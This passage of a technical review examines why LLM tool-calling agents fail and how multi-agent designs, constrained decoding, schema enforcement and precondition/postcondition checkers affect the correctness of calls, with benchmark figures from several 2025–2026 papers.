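The paper has two measures with similar names. The task-level measure is a ratio of failure rates:

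$$A_e^{\text{task}} = \frac{E_{\text{team}}}{E_{\text{single}}}, \qquad E = 1 - \text{success rate}$$

Kim and colleagues put the ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. Calculated from the average success rates, it is 1.18 (63.0/53.4) for independent agents and 1.01 for central coordination.

The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 belong to the trace-level measure, which Kim and colleagues define as the extra computation that coordination failures cause. They estimate it by analysing the tokens in run records, but give no formula. The definition is hard to reconcile with the results, because independent agents never communicate and had no coordination failures in the same paper's error counts, yet they have by far the highest amplification. Kim and colleagues use one value per arrangement for all six benchmarks. Amplification has no detectable relation to success once the equation accounts for the other measures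 (p = 0.658). The numbers may rank the designs correctly, but 17.2 is not reliable enough to use as a multiplier in a risk estimate.

Single agents lost track of an established fact in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 24.1% for independent agents and 8.3% for centrally coordinated teams. Those teams also contradicted themselves less often, in 9.1% of cases compared with 12.3% to 18.7% for single agents. But teams made errors that single agents did not, such as misreading a message or disagreeing about who does what. These errors occurred in 1.8% of cases in centrally coordinated teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams.

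Overall, teams with some form of cross-checking made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, while independent agents made 4.6% more. But the central team's average task success rate was no higher than the single agent's.

The coordinator in these teams is a model that reviews the other agents' reasoning before combining their answers, and it can make the same kinds of mistakes they do. Kim and colleagues did not test a symbolic checker, so their results can't show what one would add. The comparison also favors any form of review, because the independent agents had no way to resolve disagreements, not even a majority vote like the one that helped in the original ReAct experiments.

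### What goes wrong inside a team

A success rate doesn't show where a run went wrong. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined traces, which are full records of runs, from seven multi-agent systems. These included ChatDev, which imitates a software company, and AG2, an offshoot of AutoGen. Expert annotators worked through 150 traces to develop a classification called MAST, and a language model then applied it to a collection that now holds 1,642. It has 14 failure modes in three categories:

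| Category | Share of failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating a step (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%), losing conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the role specification (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.4% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.9%) |
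| Verification | 23.5% | Verifying incorrectly (9.1%), verifying only partly or not at all (8.2%), ending too early (6.2%) |

Secondary accounts often give other numbers. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), for example, gives 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30% from "200+ traces", figures from an earlier version. The 17.2-fold error amplification that some accounts credit to MAST comes from Kim and colleagues, who used MAST's categories to sort the errors in their own study.

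In MAST, the four most common failure modes account for more than half of the failures, and a single agent can commit all four. For example, ReAct agents were already repeating the same thoughts and calls in 2022. All seven systems in MAST use multiple agents, so it can't show whether a single agent would have failed less often.

Better verification could fix more or fewer than 23.5% of failures. A good final check could stop a bad result from any of the three categories, but Cemri and colleagues also found verification faults in successful runs, so removing one doesn't always make the task succeed. Model reviewers can also be superficial. In one of the paper's ChatDev examples, the reviewer passed a chess program that compiled but accepted illegal moves. Code that tried a few illegal moves would have exposed the fault.

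Some of MAST's failure modes don't apply to every kind of team. The systems studied for MAST have a shared coordinator and workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers teams in which each agent keeps a private context. In those teams, repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations don't arise in the same form.

Cemri and colleagues then tried to repair two of the systems. In one version of ChatDev, they rewrote the prompts to make agents keep to their roles and respect the chain of command. In another, they changed the workflow so that work went back for revision until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that every review comment had been addressed. Success on a set of programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4% with the new prompts and to 40.6% with the new workflow. These percentages match 8, 11 and 13 successes out of 32, so the gains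 may come from only a few tasks.

On mathematics problems, a prompt telling AG2's agents to verify their work raised accuracy by about five points with both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Dividing the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier clearly helped only with GPT-4o. With GPT-4, it worked less well than the verification prompt.

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) changed one feature of a team at a time and compared results on the same questions. The agents were open-weight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, and they debated mostly question-answering and coding tasks. Giving agents explicit roles had no detectable effect on failures, and going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures either. Reasoning errors were less common in the larger teams, but the majority more often overrode a correct minority.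 Arranging agents in a hierarchy made them change their answers back and forth less but did not lower the overall failure rate.

Access to a retrieval tool did help, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require facts from several documents.

Pitre and colleagues also compared failed debates with 500 successful ones. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of the debates in each group, and 91.2% of the successful debates contained at least one error of some kind. Agents kept a wrong framing of the problem after it had been corrected in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. They agreed prematurely in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. Some of this is true by definition, since a debate that never corrects a wrong answer must end with a wrong answer. Still, it is hard to argue from these results that more agents are the remedy, because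 the failed debates often already contained the correction.

### A case where splitting the roles helped

The best evidence for roles comes from a system that uses them to control what each agent reads. *Schema-Guided Scene-Graph Reasoning Based on Multi-Agent Large Language Model System* (Chen, Sawhney and colleagues, 2026) describes this system, SG2, which works with scene graphs. These are data structures that list the rooms and objects in a place and the relations between them. SG2 has a Reasoner that plans and asks questions in ordinary language, and a Retriever that writes code to get the answers from the graph. Both are given a schema, which here describes the kinds of objects and relations in the graph rather than the format of a tool call. Neither has the whole graph in its prompt.

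Within the two roles, further agents do narrower jobs. One turns the planner's requests for tools into runnable code, and another judges whether the retrieved data answers the question. If retrieval code crashes, the agent that wrote it gets the error message and tries again. Chen and colleagues built the system on AutoGen, with GPT-4o as the model.

They compared SG2 with ReAct in a simulated grid of rooms. One test asked for the colour of an object in a room next to another, identified by its contents. In the others, the system had to plan how to fetch an object from behind a locked door, with one or two obstacles in the way. ReAct normally had a tool that returned an object's attributes together with those of everything linked to it. For the ablation, Chen and colleagues replaced it with two weaker tools, which return only the IDs of the neighbours or the attributes of one object. They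 gave these same tools to a version of SG2 that could no longer write code. Each score is out of 100 trials:

| System | Colour question | One obstacle | Two obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, weak tools | 40% | 58% | 11% |
| SG2, weak tools | 47% | 93% | 70% |
| ReAct, better tool | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| SG2, writing its own code | 98% | 97% | 96% |

With identical tools, splitting the roles raised success by 35 points with one obstacle and by 59 with two. The 7-point gain on the colour question could be chance. Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to how much accumulates in the planner's prompt. With weak tools, an agent needs many calls, and a lone ReAct agent rereads all of them each time it plans, whereas the Reasoner gets only the answer to its question. On this account, the second role helps by keeping those calls out of the planner's prompt rather than by offering a second opinion.

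Giving ReAct the better tool raised its scores by 46, 36 and 84 points, each time more than the role split had added. Once ReAct had that tool, the full SG2 system beat it by 12 points on the colour question and by 3 and 1 on the fetching tasks. Chance could easily explain the last two differences.

In a second environment, a simulated household, SG2 planned all 16 chores correctly, while methods that put the whole graph in the prompt planned 12 or 13 correctly. The other methods' plans left out required steps, such as opening a closed bin before putting a plum in it. Chen and colleagues did not run ReAct in this environment. Throughout the experiments, the systems planned from a fixed snapshot and never had to react to the result of an action.

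The ablation isolates the effect of splitting roles only when the tools are poor. The full version of SG2 restores both code-writing and the agent that judges the answers, so its 51-point gain over the weak version on the colour question could come from either. Chen and colleagues also did not test a single agent that writes its own code to search the graph, which would show whether the full system needs a second role.

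## What does forcing output into a schema guarantee, and what can still go wrong?

Each model in a controller can write a malformed call, no matter how the controller divides the work. Constrained decoding prevents this by blocking invalid tokens as the model writes, so every finished call fits its schema. But it sometimes makes a wrong call harder to notice.

### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks the next token from that distribution. Before the pick, constrained decoding does three things:

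1. A parser reads the output so far and works out the grammar state, such as "at the start of a field name".
2. The software finds the allowed set, meaning the tokens that could still lead to a valid output from that state.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero (masking) and scales up the rest so that they sum to one (renormalising).

If p is the model's distribution, s the grammar state and A(s) the allowed set, the new distribution is

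$$q(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[x_t \in A(s)]}{\sum_{v \in A(s)} p(v \mid x_{<t})}$$

Suppose the schema for `cancel_reservation` permits a single field, `reservation_id`, and the model has written an opening brace and a quotation mark. The step might look like this, with made-up probabilities:

| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed? | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
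| `booking` | 0.60 | No | 0 |
| `reservation` | 0.30 | Yes | 0.75 |
| `res` | 0.10 | Yes, it can grow into `reservation_id` | 0.25 |

Without the mask, the model would probably have violated the schema by writing `booking`. The mask forces it to write `reservation_id`, then a colon, then a string, but the string can contain almost anything. Even if the schema requires exactly six letters and digits, the mistyped ID ZX41OP is as valid as the correct ZX41QP.

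Checking the whole vocabulary at every step would be slow. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) avoids this by working out in advance which tokens each grammar state allows, so the software only has to look them up. The basic method handles regular expressions, which describe flat patterns such as dates. Nested JSON also needs a stack to track the open brackets.

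Tool calls complicate schema enforcement because an agent may write ordinary text, call one of a hundred tools, and then write more text. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine that leaves the model unconstrained until the model writes a tag that opens a call to a particular tool, then applies that tool's schema until the call is complete. The engine also reuses work on parts that different schemas share, which helps when every request comes with a different set of tools. The widely used serving programs vLLM and SGLang include the engine.

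The guarantee covers only finished outputs. If the model reaches its length limit halfway through a call, the result is broken JSON.

### Why masking can favour an unlikely answer

A mask accepts any token from which some valid ending exists, however unlikely the model is to write that ending. Masking can therefore distort the relative probabilities of valid outputs. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with strings of five binary digits. Its grammar accepts 00000 and every string that starts with 1, which makes 17 valid strings. A model that picks each digit by a fair coin flip gives all 17 the same probability, so 00000 makes up 1/17 of the valid strings it generates without a mask. Masking raises that share to half, because the model starts with 0 half the time and the mask then allows only more zeros.

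The same thing can happen with tool names. Suppose an assistant has only two tools, `cancel_insurance` and `transfer_to_human`, and a customer asks to cancel a flight. The model starts with `cancel_` 90% of the time and writes `transfer_to_human` the other 10%. After `cancel_`, it writes `flight` 99% of the time and `insurance` 1%.

| Output | Model alone | Masked at each step | Model alone, invalid outputs discarded |
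|---|---|---|---|
| `cancel_flight` (no such tool) | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |
| `cancel_insurance` | 0.9% | 90% | 8.3% |
| `transfer_to_human` | 10% | 10% | 91.7% |

The last column is the model's own distribution conditioned on validity:

$$p(x \mid \text{valid}) = \frac{p(x) \cdot \mathbf{1}[x \text{ is valid}]}{\sum_{x'} p(x') \cdot \mathbf{1}[x' \text{ is valid}]}$$

To sample valid outputs in proportion to the model's own probabilities, the software would have to multiply each allowed token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing without constraints, would produce a valid output. That chance is 1% after `cancel_` and 100% after `transfer_`. Computing it exactly requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which *GrammarRL* (2026) describes as generally impractical.

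Özgü and colleagues instead trained a small add-on to estimate the chance from the parser's state. On database queries and logic formulas, the add-on cut the KL divergence between the output distribution and the ideal one by a factor of about four to five, and took at most 1.25 times as long as masking. They did not test it on tool calls.

#### Validating afterwards

The alternative is to let the model write freely, check the output against the schema, and try again if it fails. If every attempt starts from the same prompt, the accepted outputs follow the distribution in the last column of the table exactly. This takes about nine attempts per call in this example, and no fixed number of attempts guarantees a valid output. JSON Schema's *dottxt case study* gives cost, delay and the lack of a guarantee as reasons to constrain the output from the start.

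But masking also prevents failed checks, which can be useful. A rejected call to `cancel_flight` is good evidence that the customer wants something none of the tools can do, and a controller could respond by asking a human. With masking, the software receives only a valid call to `cancel_insurance`, so that evidence is lost.

This doesn't mean that masking makes the right answer less likely. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that it can't, as long as the prompt and the model's prior reasoning stay the same and the constraint permits the right answer. If Y* is the right answer and $Z_t$ is the share of probability that the mask leaves in place at step t on the way to Y*, then

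$$P_{\text{masked}}(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \ge P(Y^*)$$

because no $Z_t$ exceeds 1. In the table, `transfer_to_human` stays at 10%. The damage lies elsewhere, in the 89.1% of outputs that any parser would have rejected and that now pass as valid calls.

### Orders that fit the schema and are still wrong

*When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) measured how often schema-valid output is wrong. Its benchmark, OrderBench, has 300 requests to a restaurant with a seven-item menu. The model turns each request into a JSON object that accepts the order, asks for clarification, or rejects the order on safety grounds. Some requests are simple, while others involve allergies, diets, items that aren't on the menu, or changes that apply to only one of several dishes.

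Li ran four open models in two modes. In both, the prompt contained the schema, and in schema mode the provider also enforced it. Each cell gives the result without enforcement, then with it:

| Model | Fits the schema | Fully correct | Unsafe acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% → 100% | 83.0% → 81.3% | 0.3% → 0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% → 100% | 31.3% → 30.7% | 15.0% → 14.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.7% → 100% | 31.7% → 36.0% | 13.3% → 8.3% |
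| Gemma-2-2B | 91.7% → 100% | 0% → 2.0% | 45.0% → 41.7% |

An unsafe acceptance is an order that the system should have rejected, such as satay noodles for a customer with a peanut allergy. With the schema enforced, Gemma made this error in 41.7% of cases while producing valid JSON. Enforcement significantly reduced unsafe acceptances for Gemma and Llama but left most of them in place. It made no detectable difference on any measure for the two models that already followed the schema.

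When a customer asked for a "Classic burger with pineapple", Qwen3 accepted the order and listed pineapple as an add-on, though the restaurant doesn't offer it. A stricter schema that listed the permitted add-ons for each dish would have rejected pineapple as an add-on. The order might still have been wrong, because the model could have picked a permitted topping instead of asking the customer, much as in the `cancel_insurance` example.

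The other customer wanted two vegan bowls, only one of them with avocado, but Qwen3 ordered two bowls with avocado. A stricter schema would not prevent this error, because it would still have to allow that order for customers who want it.

An object counts as fully correct only if it matches the reference exactly, including every stated allergy and dietary constraint, so some failures are harmless. In schema mode, GPT-OSS got only 37% of the 30 dietary conflicts fully right, but it chose the wrong status only about four times across all 300 cases. In most of the dietary-conflict failures, then, it correctly declined to accept the order but got some other detail of the object wrong.

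The requests are also built from templates, and each is a single message, whereas a real assistant could read the order back and let the customer correct it. Li warns against treating the rates as estimates for an actual restaurant. But the comparison between the two modes doesn't depend on a realistic restaurant, and it shows that outputs can all be valid at almost any level of correctness.

### Forcing the choice of a tool

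Constraining the tool's name can help a great deal when a model tends to invent names. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Its remedy, PA-Tool, renames the tools to suit the model rather than constraining the output. It shows the model a tool's description, asks it 32 times for a name, and adopts the suggestion with the most close variants among the others. The idea is that a name the model keeps suggesting is one it saw often in training. For Llama3.1-8B, the new names cut the number of invented tools by 80% on the MetaTool benchmark.

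They also tested constrained decoding with a schema that listed all the valid tool names and a "None" option. RoTBench tests whether the model picks the right tool, and the "Reliability" part of MetaTool tests whether it recognises that no tool fits.

| Model | RoTBench, free | RoTBench, constrained | Reliability, free | Reliability, constrained | Reliability, constrained with new names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
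| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.4% | 65.7% | 83.6% | 60.9% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 78.4% | 84.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 56.2% | 62.9% | 43.6% | 72.3% | 65.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 58.1% | 64.8% | 53.5% | 66.2% | 66.3% |

The RoTBench gains are large for the Qwen models, which often failed because of their formatting, and smaller for the Llama models. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 49.5% to 78.1%, but it still identified both the right tool and the right set of parameters in only 31.4% of cases, up from 20.0%.

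On Reliability, Qwen2.5-3B fell from 83.6% to 60.9%. Lee, Song and colleagues suggest that the list of names probably led the model to choose a tool even when none was suitable. This is plausible because the format requires a "selected tool" and most of the permitted answers are tools. But "None" was also permitted, and none of the other three models did worse. Llama3.2-3B improved by almost 29 points. So the drop shows only that a forced choice can make a model do worse. The new names recovered more than half of the loss for Qwen2.5-3B, perhaps because a model that is already likely to produce the real names needs less correction from the mask.

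A schema can also help as documentation, without any masking. In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) gave a small model the same information about its tools either as prose or as JSON schemas, and had it diagnose software faults. With schemas, the average number of invalid calls per run fell from 5.39 to 3.72, but the average number of valid calls that did nothing useful rose from 0.93 to 3.03. More detailed error messages made no difference to either figure.

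In this pilot, schemas seem to have turned malformed mistakes into well-formed ones. But the pilot had only eight tasks, and its 0.5-billion-parameter model solved none of them under any condition, so it can't show how schemas affect an agent that can complete the tasks.

### Does a required format harm reasoning?

All of these errors could occur even if the format had no effect on how well the model reasons. Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether it affects reasoning.

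*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started the argument over whether structured output hurts performance. It compared free text with several kinds of structured output on models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. Structured output often lowered scores on reasoning tasks, and stricter formats generally lowered them more. It often improved scores on classification tasks, where the model picks from a fixed list of answers.

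One of their own findings explains part of the loss. On a task that asks for the last letters of several names, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always wrote the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it produced the answer before any reasoning. When they later tested GPT-4o mini with a schema that the provider strictly enforced, the differences from free text were small and mixed. Scores with the schema were about three points lower on school mathematics, one point lower on tracking shuffled objects, and three points higher on last letters.

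Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, replied on behalf of .txt, a company that develops structured generation software. His main objection was that the prompts differed. One of the prompts for structured output told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or showing a schema. Kurt rewrote the prompts, reran three tasks with Llama 3 8B, and found that structured output did slightly better on all of them:

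| Task | Free text | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77% | 78% |
| Last letters | 73% | 77% |
| Shuffled objects | 41% | 44% |

The company has a commercial interest in the result, and the gains are small. A four-point gain on the 150 last-letter questions is only six more correct answers. But the criticism of the prompts is right, and it applies to any comparison that changes the instructions and the decoding at once.

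#### Separating the prompt from the mask

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it with masking. They gave six open models problems in mathematics, science and logic, and asked for answers in free text or in one of four formats, with and without masking. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when masking also enforced it. They found a statistically significant effect in 39 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of these the effect appeared even without masking. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore came from asking for the format.

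Asking for structured output may reduce accuracy by changing how much the model writes. The structured answer was shorter than the free one in 71% of pairs, and correct answers turned wrong most often where the length changed most. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2.

Three of the four commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format. But when the provider enforced XML through masking, GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score fell by 59 points, because the model often filled the answer field with a placeholder instead of solving the problem. It did not have this problem with JSON, probably because its training on structured output had focused on JSON.

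Nguyen and colleagues also kept the prompts the same, but found that masking helped. Both results can hold because the two groups scored answers differently. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick tried to recover the answer from malformed output, so they measured reasoning alone. Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the software couldn't extract it. Their measure is more relevant to tool calls, because software has to parse a call before running it.

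Nguyen and colleagues also distinguish between constraints on format and constraints on which answers are possible. Across eleven open models, enforcing the format alone gave small gains, which were smallest where the model already followed instructions. Requiring exactly four letters in the answer to a question about four names gave more consistent gains, of up to 17.4 points, because the constraint contains information about the task. A schema that lists the only three fare classes can help in the same way if the right one is on the list.

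#### What this means for tool calls

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick warn against extending their results to function calling, where the constraints are part of what makes a call correct. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested a task closer to function calling, in which Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 meeting requests into calls to a calendar tool. Every call fitted the schema, both when only the prompt asked for JSON and when the decoder enforced the schema, but enforcement reduced the share of correct calls from 91.5% to 48.0%. Almost all the extra errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. Retrying after a failed schema check wouldn't fix these errors, because the wrong calls pass the check.

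The model's unconstrained outputs already fitted the schema every time, so with the same prompt, a mask that blocked only schema violations would have had almost nothing to block. Masking therefore can't fully explain the result. Something else must have differed, perhaps the prompt's wording or a decoder that also fixed details the schema leaves open, such as spacing or field order. The result is a good reason to test a particular combination of model and decoder before relying on it, but it is weak evidence against constrained decoding in general.

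In Ray's larger test, the measured effect of enforcing a schema again depended heavily on the scoring. Across three models with under 2 billion parameters, enforcing a schema that had room only for the answer cut accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%. But many of the correct answers without enforcement were in JSON that software couldn't use. Counting only usable correct answers, accuracy was 12.0% without enforcement and 11.0% with it. One of the three models, SmolLM2, did better with the schema.

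Ray advises letting the model reason freely and applying the constraint late. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group as *Constrained Decoding*, does this in a single pass by switching on the constraint when the model writes a trigger token. Engines such as XGrammar-2 already constrain tool calls this way, and a ReAct agent already writes its thought before the call. The remaining risk is in arguments the model has to calculate, such as a refund or a meeting's end time, if it hasn't done the calculation before the call begins, because the schema leaves no room to work it out during the call.

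## How does a checker use preconditions and effects to accept or reject a call?

To tell whether an order exists or whether the agent has ever looked it up, a checker needs a record of the facts known so far and a contract for each tool, in addition to a schema. The contract lists what must be true before a call and what should be true after it.

The usual notation comes from a logic that the computer scientist Tony Hoare published in 1969 for reasoning about programs:

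$$\{P\}\ \text{call}\ \{Q\}$$

P is the precondition, a test on the record before the call, and Q is the postcondition, a test on the result. Hoare wanted to prove from a program's code that Q must hold afterwards if P held before. An agent's checker usually doesn't have access to the tool's code, so it lets the tool run and tests Q on the result. If the result passes, the checker adds the call's effects to the record.

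### A refund, step by step

Suppose Ana tells a shop's chat assistant that her kettle arrived broken and she wants her money back. She has logged in, so the record starts with one typed entry, the string `email = ana@example.com`. The assistant has two tools:

| Tool | Precondition | Postcondition | Effects on the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find_order(email)` | `email` matches the record | The result has an order ID, a status and a total | Adds `order_id`, `status` and `total` |
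| `issue_refund(order_id, amount)` | `order_id` matches the record, `status` is "delivered", and `amount` is at most `total` | The result has a refund ID and the requested amount | Adds `refund_id` and sets `status` to "refunded" |

The model starts by guessing an order ID, and the run goes like this:

| Call from the model | What the checker does | Record afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `issue_refund(order_id="W1024", amount=39.00)` | Blocks the call and returns an error: "No order_id on record. Call find_order first." | `email` |
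| `find_order(email="ana@example.com")` | Runs the call and accepts the result | `email`, `order_id = W1042`, `status = delivered`, `total = 39.00` |
| `issue_refund(order_id="W1042", amount=39.00)` | Runs the call and accepts the result | The same, plus `refund_id = R77`, and now `status = refunded` |

The checker can write that error message without a model, by searching the contracts for a tool whose effects include `order_id`. After the last update, the status is no longer "delivered", so if the model repeats the refund call, the precondition fails and Ana doesn't get paid twice.

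A failed postcondition is harder to handle than a failed precondition because the tool has already run. If the payment service returns an empty reply, the checker can keep that reply out of the record, but the money may already have left the shop's account.

### Testing results as well as calls

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, built a full agent around contracts of this kind. The model reads the request and the record, then either answers or describes what it needs a tool to do. The rest of each round works as follows:

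1. A search over the tool descriptions picks ten candidates, and a small model ranks them.
2. The checker drops every candidate whose precondition fails.
3. The system picks a remaining candidate, fills in its arguments and runs it.
4. If the result passes the postcondition, the system adds it to the record and to the model's context.
5. If not, the system discards the result, marks the tool as failed and tries another candidate. When no candidate is left, the task ends in failure.

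Step 2 works like masking in constrained decoding, but it masks whole tools instead of tokens. Step 5 is fine for looking up the weather but dangerous for refunds, because the published algorithm never undoes a call. If a refund goes through but its reply fails the test, the system moves on to the next tool that can issue refunds. The algorithm also bars a failed tool for the rest of the task, even if the only problem was a bad argument, and even though the system prompt encourages the model to try the same tool again with different parameters.

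Liu and colleagues tested the system on ToolBench, which has over 16,000 web services, and on 118 tasks from MCP-Universe, which uses live tools for navigation, code repositories and finance. These are the results with GPT-5.2:

| System | ToolBench pass rate, three task groups | MCP-Universe, average success |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 63.5%, 65.0%, 58.3% | 36.0% |
| DFSDT (depth-first search) | 70.0%, 75.3%, 63.8% | 38.3% |
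| ToolChain* (search over tool sequences) | 82.8%, 90.5%, 88.5% | 51.5% |
| ToolGate without contracts | 69.2%, 74.5%, 62.5% | 37.6% |
| ToolGate, preconditions only | 75.5%, 82.8%, 79.2% | 46.2% |
| ToolGate, postconditions only | 81.2%, 89.2%, 86.4% | 52.5% |
| ToolGate, both | 85.5%, 93.0%, 91.8% | 57.0% |

Two other baselines, LATS and Tool-Planner, did worse than ToolChain*. The full system also had the highest pass and success rates with the other three models tested. But it beat ToolChain* by only six or seven tasks on MCP-Universe.

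The last four rows are more informative because they compare the same agent with each half of the contract on or off. On MCP-Universe, preconditions alone added 8.6 points, postconditions alone added 14.9, and the two together added 19.4. The combined gain is a little less than the sum of the separate gains, so the two caught some of the same failures. Without either, the agent did slightly worse than plain depth-first search.

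Preconditions blocked more calls than postconditions (17.6% of all calls versus 11.8%) but contributed less to success, probably because a call with an invented file ID would have failed anyway and the tool's error would have alerted the model. The most common postcondition failure, in 6.3% of calls, was an empty result returned with a success code. An agent without the test can easily mistake this for progress. But an empty result is sometimes correct, such as when a customer with no unpaid invoices asks about them.

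Two inconsistencies in the ToolGate paper are reasons to want a replication. The paper reports that the precondition test blocked 8.4% of all calls because of invented argument values, but the published algorithm runs that test before the arguments exist. Liu and colleagues also conclude by describing ToolGate as a way to evaluate when models should refuse to use tools, but the rest of the paper describes a different system.

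### A validator inside the ReAct loop

*ReacTOD* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) adds a simpler checker to a ReAct loop of at most six rounds. The task is dialogue state tracking, keeping an up-to-date list of what a customer has asked for, such as the area of a hotel or the arrival time of a taxi. The model has one tool to classify the customer's intent, one to submit values, and one to fetch earlier messages.

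A deterministic validator tests each call before the call runs. It checks that the tool exists and that the model has classified the intent before submitting values. It also compares names and values with a schema and rejects vague references, such as "restaurant" where a restaurant's name belongs. If the value submitted for a taxi's arrival time isn't a time, the model gets an error identifying the field and the expected format, HH:MM. The stored list changes only after the values pass.

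The table shows joint goal accuracy, which counts a turn as correct only if every value in the list is right. MultiWOZ covers five domains, such as hotels and trains. The Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset (SGD) covers 26 services, and its score is an average over them. "No loop" means one call to classify the intent and one to extract the values, with no chance to correct either.

| Model | MultiWOZ, no loop | MultiWOZ, full system | SGD, no loop | SGD, full system |
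|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 39.3% | 47.3% | 45.5% | 57.3% |
| Gemma3-12B | 42.7% | 45.1% | 53.3% | 55.6% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 43.4% | 52.7% | 56.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 46.4% | 51.5% | 56.4% | 64.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.7% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 80.7% |

With Qwen3-32B, the earlier method FnCTOD scored 40.4% on MultiWOZ, about 11 points below the full system. The comparison with earlier work on SGD is much less reliable because SRP, the rival method, scored 45.2% when Lin and colleagues reran it with Claude Opus 4.6, but its developers had reported 88.7% with the older GPT-4 Turbo.

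Lin and colleagues tested the loop without the validator, using one model on one dataset. Qwen3-8B's score on MultiWOZ fell from 47.3% to 43.0%, so the validator accounts for 4.3 points of the total gain and the loop for the other 3.7. They conclude that the improvement comes from the error messages rather than the extra attempts. The test doesn't quite establish that, because without a validator the model also has less reason to try again. A fairer control would reject the same calls without explaining why.

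The validator intervened on 683 of 7,372 turns, and in 636 of those the model then produced output that passed. This 93% "self-correction" rate counts outputs that passed the validator, whether or not they were correct. Two-thirds of the error messages concerned the order or choice of tools, most often because the model had submitted values without classifying the intent. These rules are specific to this controller, and breaking them doesn't necessarily mean that the values were wrong. The validator also accepts some wrong values, such as "east" when the customer asked for a hotel in the west, and more than half of all turns still contained an error at the end.

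### Contracts before the model proposes a call

The software can also use a contract before the model makes a call. For example, if the record has no order ID, the software could hide the refund tool from the model.

Babu and Iyer (2026), in *Contract2Tool*, tested a strict version of this idea. At each step, a filter uses the contracts to show only the tool that the task needs next. They gave it 102 tasks involving calendars, email and files, with a library of 100 made-up tools and simulated results. The figures are averages over four models:

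| Tools shown at each step | Success | Wrong calls per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 77.5% | 1.46 | 26,172 |
| Five best keyword matches | 62.0% | 2.27 | 4,482 |
| One, using correct contracts | 99.0% | 0.01 | 2,532 |
| One, using learned contracts | 98.0% | 0.02 | 2,528 |

A short list is not enough by itself, since the model did worse when shown five keyword matches than when shown all 100 tools. But when only one tool is visible, the filter has already selected it, and the model only has to fill in the arguments. The filter can do this only if the goal is available as facts it can match against the contracts. These tasks provided such facts, but a real customer's message would first need to be interpreted.

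The learned contracts are the main contribution, because writing contracts for thousands of tools by hand takes a lot of work. A model reads what is known about a tool and lists the facts the tool requires and produces. Claude Opus 4.8 produced the best set, working from both documentation and traces of past runs, but only 77% of its contracts matched the reference exactly. Most of the other 23% were harmless, because a contract with an extra field can still lead to the right tool.

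The errors mattered much more when the models had documentation but no traces. The filter showed the right next tool in 84.1% of steps, a wrong one in about 8%, and none in the rest. At the benchmark's average of 2.8 steps per task, only about 62% of tasks would have the right tool available throughout if errors were independent. In a typical mistake, the models inferred from the documentation for a calendar search that it produces a list of events, but the tool for updating an event needs an event identifier. The filter can't connect the two tools unless the search's contract lists the identifier as an effect.

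Traces fixed this completely, because they show which facts appear after each call. But the traces came mostly from correct runs of the benchmark's own workflows, so they covered the effects that the test tasks needed. Logs from a real company would have more gaps, which Babu and Iyer list as a limitation.

#### Planning backwards from missing fields

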